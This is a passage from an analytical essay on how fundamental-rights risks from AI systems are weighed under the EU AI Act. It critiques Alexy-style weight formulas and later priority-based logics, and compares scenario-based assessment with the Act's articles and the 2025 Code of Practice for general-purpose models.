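The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that balancing has no rational standards, so judges weigh rights arbitrarily or by habit. Alexy replies that judges give reasons for calling an interference light or serious, and that others can examine those reasons. The *Titanic* case partly supports this reply. Few people would deny that mocking the officer's disability was a serious injury. But Alexy concedes that people can disagree about how serious an injury "born Murderer" was, and the damages for that phrase depended on that judgment.

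Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Heidelberg raised a related difficulty about the draft AI Act in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022). They argue that fundamental rights are ambiguous, so anyone who measures risks to them must first choose an interpretation. For instance, an assessor who scores how much software that predicts reoffending harms equality must first decide what equality requires of that software. They argue that choosing a metric, adding risks together and setting an acceptable level of risk are also value judgements.

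Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can assign binding numbers to EU rights in advance, and that attempts to rank them strictly have failed. They say they use numbers for clarity and that non-numerical comparisons could replace them. One such comparison ranks one option above another if it is better for at least one value and worse for none. This would seldom help here, because a ban is better for defendants but worse for public safety.

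They also concede that their model assumes commensurability, meaning that different values share a common measure. They cite the economist Amartya Sen for the view that people can choose rationally without such a measure. That is a good reply to the claim that conflicts between rights cannot be resolved rationally, but it does not justify dividing the weight of one right by the weight of another.

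Gasiola and colleagues offer a more developed defence based on ordinal scales, which rank things without measuring how far apart they are. A court that lets data protection outweigh the freedom to conduct a business is ranking the two in this way, and over many decisions an observer can work out how the court weighs them. The EU's Court of Justice already judges how serious an interference with a right is when it decides whether that interference is proportionate.

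This makes ranking defensible, but the weight formula needs more than a ranking. If the four levels had the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2, 4 and 16, their order would be the same. Yet a ban that protects a value of moderate importance would score 4/2 = 2 and pass, whereas on the original scale it scores 8 and fails, even though nothing about the software, the defendants or the law has changed. A ranking can be used to answer Alexy's question of whether the reason is at least as strong as the interference, but "four times as strong" has no meaning in a ranking.

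Critics can reject the formula and still accept proportionality. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's theory only partly describes the German court's decisions, so criticism of the theory does not automatically apply to the court's practice. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* argues that critics of balancing also need an alternative, and considers options such as a reduced proportionality test without weighing and categorical interpretations of rights. The AI Act's bans resemble the second option, the categorical approach that Novelli and colleagues wanted to loosen.

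### Priorities instead of scores

Rotolo and Novelli later tried to keep the balancing but drop most of the arithmetic. Their July 2025 chapter with three new co-authors, *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo et al., 2025), retains hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response but replaces the weight formula with a logic of priorities. It combines definitional balancing, which resolves a conflict between rights and states a rule for when the same solution should apply again, with defeasible reasoning, which draws conclusions that new facts or changed priorities can overturn. For example, an assessor might conclude that police may use facial recognition because it prevents crime and no milder tool would do, then withdraw that conclusion when an audit finds bias.

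Their main example is a university that uses AI to allocate scholarships. Ferrigno and colleagues describe three deployment scenarios, each of which promotes some rights and may demote (set back) others:

| Scenario | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Students consent, and the system stores minimal data | Privacy, non-discrimination, dignity | None listed |
| No consent; transparent system; low income decides | Social assistance | Privacy |
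| No consent; transparent system; academic performance decides | Merit | Privacy |

The assessor then ranks the affected rights by priority for each scenario, and the logic selects the highest-ranked right that the scenario does not demote. Suppose the university ranks privacy above social assistance. In the scenario based on income, the system demotes privacy, so the logic selects social assistance. This result does not mean that the loss of privacy was justified.

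Ferrigno and colleagues reintroduce numerical scores to compare scenarios. In a list of y rights, the right in position x scores y/x. The assessor adds the scores of the adopted rights, subtracts those of the demoted rights, and looks for the set of scenarios with the highest total. If privacy ranks first and social assistance second, the income scenario scores 2/2 − 2/1 = −1, so the university should not design the system for it. If the order is reversed, the scenario scores 2/1 − 2/2 = 1 and becomes acceptable. The outcome therefore depends on the ranking, which the university or someone else still has to justify.

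The new scores depend on the length of the list of rights, which is arbitrary, like the scale in the old formula. Losing the highest-ranked right counts for 2 points in a list of two rights and 5 points in a list of five, so an assessor can make the same loss look worse by listing more rights.

Giving up the earlier numbers lets an outsider see which fact demoted which right and what order of priority the assessor used, and challenge either. The result is also more useful to a designer, because it identifies which uses of a system to allow. But promotion and demotion have no degrees, so storing one unnecessary postal address and publishing every applicant's medical history would count equally as demoting privacy. The logic also cannot represent the probability of harm, which is half of the Act's definition of risk, and it does not produce a legal category.

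In December 2025, Rotolo and three co-authors took the logical approach further in *Normative Risk Assessment in the AI Act* (Ferrigno, Billi et al., 2025). The paper presents DLRisk, a formal framework built on defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions whose conclusions can be revised. DLRisk ranks rights, records which facts lower a right's rank, and detects conflicts between rights and the setting in which someone deploys a system. It is meant to explain the trade-offs to people who check compliance.

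Novelli has continued to work on measurement. Gasiola and colleagues cite *Quantifying values*, a 2026 paper by Sass, Novelli and Zio, among the works that propose ways to rate the severity of harm.

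## Applying the method under the Act and to general-purpose AI

Novelli and colleagues proposed three uses for their method in 2024. Authorities could use it to move AI systems between risk categories, and companies could use it either to show that a listed system poses no significant risk or to manage risks internally. Novelli and colleagues called recategorisation by authorities the least practicable use, because the Act follows the model of EU product-safety law and was already nearly finished.

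### Moving systems between categories

For the first use, the European Commission would issue implementing acts (rules for applying an EU law) that list the main drivers of risk for each area in Annex III, the extrinsic risks to consider, and the abstract weight of each principle in the proportionality test. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act, could do this work. National authorities would then build the scenarios and run the tests case by case.

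This would probably require substantial changes to the text of the Act, although Novelli and colleagues think it would not. Article 5 bans certain practices, so an authority that moved one of them to a lower category would be breaking the law it enforces. The EU treaties also reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators, and the relative weight of privacy and public safety seems to be one of them, so the Commission could not set it.

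The adopted Act gives national authorities a narrower power. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must make the company remove the danger. The authority judges one system in its actual circumstances, as Novelli and colleagues wanted, but it can only add to a company's duties, not relax them for a system that turns out to be safer than its category suggests.

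### Uses within companies

In the second use, a deployer would apply the method to a system on the high-risk list and reclassify it if the risk proved insignificant. Novelli and colleagues would extend this option to banned systems. Under the adopted Act, however, the provider makes the assessment, and the system must meet one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). A low result in the risk matrix is not one of them, although the method could help a provider explain why its system poses no significant risk.

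The third use concerns Article 9, which requires a risk-management process throughout a high-risk system's life. The process must identify known and foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, take account of data collected after the system goes on sale, and lead to suitable safeguards. Novelli and colleagues assign this duty to deployers, but Article 16 of the adopted Act gives it to providers. Gasiola and colleagues also include deployers, writing that "providers and deployers" assess risks under Article 9. Article 26 separately requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, have competent staff oversee the system, monitor how it works, and suspend its use if necessary.

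The distinction matters because the provider and the deployer know different things. The provider of the applicant-ranking program can check its training data for bias, but it cannot know whether migrants at a particular staffing agency will have a way to complain. It can only describe likely scenarios, such as one where a recruiter reads every application and one where nobody does, and decide which safeguards each needs. The four determinants help with this, and the lack of a rule for converting drivers into a risk category matters less because the program is already high-risk and the provider only has to compare safeguards.

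The method fits best with Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Novelli and colleagues wanted their scenario model to make this assessment more accurate, and thought their proportionality test could also be relevant. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, what specific harms they could suffer, and what oversight and complaint procedures will exist. These requirements largely correspond to hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. The frequency of use would also help to settle which event a probability describes, since a court, for example, would know how many defendants its software scores each year.

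Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that ranks job applicants would have to carry out the assessment, while a private staffing agency usually would not, even though its applicants face much greater risk. Ferrigno and colleagues also describe a six-week period for equality bodies and other interested groups to comment, but that requirement comes from the Parliament's 2023 text and is not in the adopted article.

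### Cost, uneven enforcement and risk hacking

Novelli and colleagues accept that detailed assessments could be costly and complicated, and suggest three ways to reduce the burden. The Commission could list the main drivers for each area, so companies would not have to start from nothing. Software could automate part of the work. Authorities could begin with a few deployers of less risky systems and improve the procedure before extending it to others.

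The list of drivers is the most useful of these suggestions. It would bring back some of the standardisation that the proposal criticises, but it would set only the questions in advance, not the answers. Automation would help collect data but would be much less help in deciding how serious a wrongful detention is. A trial on less risky systems would be cheap and safe but would reveal little about the cases where putting a system in the wrong risk category does most harm.

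A second objection is that national authorities would apply the Act differently. Novelli and colleagues reply that risk assessment must be sensitive to context, and that the Commission would supervise the authorities and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say. They consider the Court especially important because some member states have been backsliding on the EU's fundamental values.

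This reply deals with only part of the problem. Two countries might classify the same software differently because their courts use it differently, a result the method is meant to produce, or because their assessors disagree about identical circumstances. To tell these cases apart, the Commission would have to compare files from 27 countries, and the Court can rule only on disputes that reach it.

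Risk hacking, in which companies choose the calculation that lowers their risk category, is harder to prevent. Suppose a provider tests a system 50 times and finds serious harm in nine. The observed rate is 18%, which is minimal risk in Novelli and colleagues' matrix. But the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in such a small sample, extends to about 31%, which would make the system high-risk. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an assessor could use the upper end out of caution or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation. Novelli and colleagues do not say which figure to use.

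Companies would be most tempted to engage in risk hacking in the second use, where a lower estimate could free them from the high-risk duties. This is one of the two uses that Novelli and colleagues consider more feasible. But the lack of a common method also invites risk hacking. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment or in its later guidelines. A shared procedure would at least let an authority compare companies' assumptions, if it also fixed the event, the statistical estimate and the meaning of each severity level.

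### The argument about general-purpose AI

The Act classifies AI systems largely by their intended purpose, but a large language model can draft a contract, write computer code or advise someone about an illness. Novelli and colleagues argue that developers who cannot foresee a model's uses cannot foresee which rights it will affect, so its field of use cannot determine its risk. An earlier amendment would have treated all general-purpose AI as high-risk. Novelli and colleagues feared that this would hold back innovation, and risk scenarios seemed to them the only way to distinguish between cases.

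In 2023, Novelli, Floridi and colleagues sketched how the four determinants would apply to a language model for dialogue, like the one behind ChatGPT. The hazards were the model's opacity, the size of its dataset, and poor or misused training data. Copyright and privacy were exposed to harm, and poverty, age, ethnicity or lack of education could make people more vulnerable to discrimination or misinformation. Responses included human oversight and differential privacy, which adds noise during training to prevent attackers from extracting personal information. They also mentioned unclear liability as an extrinsic risk and barriers to new competitors as an ancillary one.

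However, this example describes a model rather than a scenario. It specifies no particular user or task, and it doesn't assign a likelihood, a severity or a category. A chatbot that suggests birthday messages would have the same list of drivers as one that tells asylum seekers their appeal deadlines, so an assessor would have to redo the assessment for each use to distinguish between them.

Ferrigno and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025 by dividing a model's general purpose into families of uses, and each family into specific scenarios. For a model that generates legal texts, one family might be judicial decision-making, with separate scenarios for summarising documents, finding earlier cases and predicting judgments. They claim that the scenarios for general-purpose models with systemic risk include all those for high-risk systems, plus others.

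Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because the software that controls a lift's brakes can be high-risk without involving a general-purpose model. The claim works better as advice to consider every high-risk use that customers could build on such a model, and then to look beyond those uses.

Ferrigno and colleagues also extend their scoring of rights from single scenarios to whole families of uses. If legal drafting scores 5 and predicting judgments scores −3, the provider should design the model for drafting alone. The provider of a specialised product can do this, but the provider of a general-purpose model has little control over its use once anyone can download it, even if the terms forbid some uses.

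### The Act's rules for general-purpose models

The adopted Act deals with general-purpose models' lack of a specific purpose by separating them from the products built on them. A company that turns a language model into an applicant-ranking program becomes the provider of a high-risk system because the program has a specific purpose. The model's own provider has other duties, such as documenting it. The Act can therefore avoid treating all general-purpose AI alike without using scenarios.

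The Act adds stricter duties for models with systemic risk. It defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, describes two ways a model can enter this group under Article 51. The first is to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The second is designation by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

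The threshold is easy to check but does not reflect who uses a model or for what. It can also become outdated. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice for these models warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Novelli and colleagues similarly object that fixed categories cannot keep up with technology. But the experts recommended updating the threshold and considering measures of capability, not classifying models by scenario.

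RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the duties under Article 55. Providers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other security threats. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice or by other adequate means.

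### Scenarios in the Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also uses risk scenarios. Providers that sign it must first identify their model's systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) lists four that they must always include: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers then develop scenarios in which each risk might materialise, but the Code only requires the number and detail of these scenarios to be "appropriate".

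The next step is risk modelling, in which the provider works out how the model could lead to the harm. The provider then estimates probability and severity and decides whether the risk is acceptable. To decide this, it must define measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that might fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

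| Point | Novelli and colleagues | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Object of assessment | One system in one setting | One model, including its different versions |
| Sources of risk | Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response | The model's capabilities and tendencies, its tools and its context |
| Interactions | Aggregate, compounding or cascading drivers | Compounding or cascading effects are one feature of systemic risks |
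| Estimate | Likelihood and severity in a fixed matrix | Probability and severity in a score, matrix or other suitable format |
| Limit | A weight formula result from 1 to 4 | Tiers that the provider defines and justifies, with a safety margin |
| Benefits | Part of the proportionality test | Not mentioned in the rule on acceptance |
| Result | One of four legal categories | Whether the provider may proceed |

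The two approaches are most alike in their early steps, which identify how a harm could come about and estimate how likely and severe it would be. In the Code, however, a scenario never determines a legal category, because the model is already in the systemic-risk group before the provider writes the scenario. The Code also gives less weight to the people at risk. Providers may interview vulnerable groups, and the number of users counts as a source of risk, but the tiers depend mainly on what the model can do.

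The Code also leaves providers considerable room for risk hacking, because they write the scenarios and define the tiers. But it does more than the 2024 proposal to limit this danger. Before releasing a model, a provider must send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The provider must normally also have independent outside experts test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the provider cannot find qualified experts.

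As of December 2026, it is still unclear how strictly the Commission will check all this. The duties already apply, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026, only four months ago, as the start of enforcement, when the Commission could begin to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

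### Evidence of influence

Several parts of EU law resemble the proposal, but the most obvious ones predate it, so it can't have influenced them. The Parliament's test of significant risk appeared in a compromise text in May 2023 and in the position it adopted that June. Novelli and colleagues discussed the test in their first article, published in July. The Commission's original draft of the Act, from April 2021, already included the vulnerability of the people affected and the protection existing law offered them among the Article 7 criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list.

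The Code of Practice came later, so its drafters could have drawn on the proposal, but its provisions on scenarios, modelling and acceptance refer only to the Act. The Code also does not organise risk by hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, as the proposal does, and it often uses "vulnerability" for a weakness in the model, such as safeguards that an attacker can remove. Its capability tiers look more like the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2023. Scenarios, risk matrices and cascading effects are common in risk management, so their presence in the Code is weak evidence of a link. An acknowledgement in a document from the Parliament, the Commission or the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, would be much stronger evidence.

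Other researchers have cited the proposal, without necessarily adopting its method. Gasiola and colleagues, for example, cite the 2024 article as one of several attempts to formalise the balancing of rights and to rate the severity of harm, but they recommend assessing severity first and do not use the article's matrix. Ferrigno and colleagues cite both articles and build on the proposal much more directly, but Rotolo and Novelli are among Ferrigno's co-authors.
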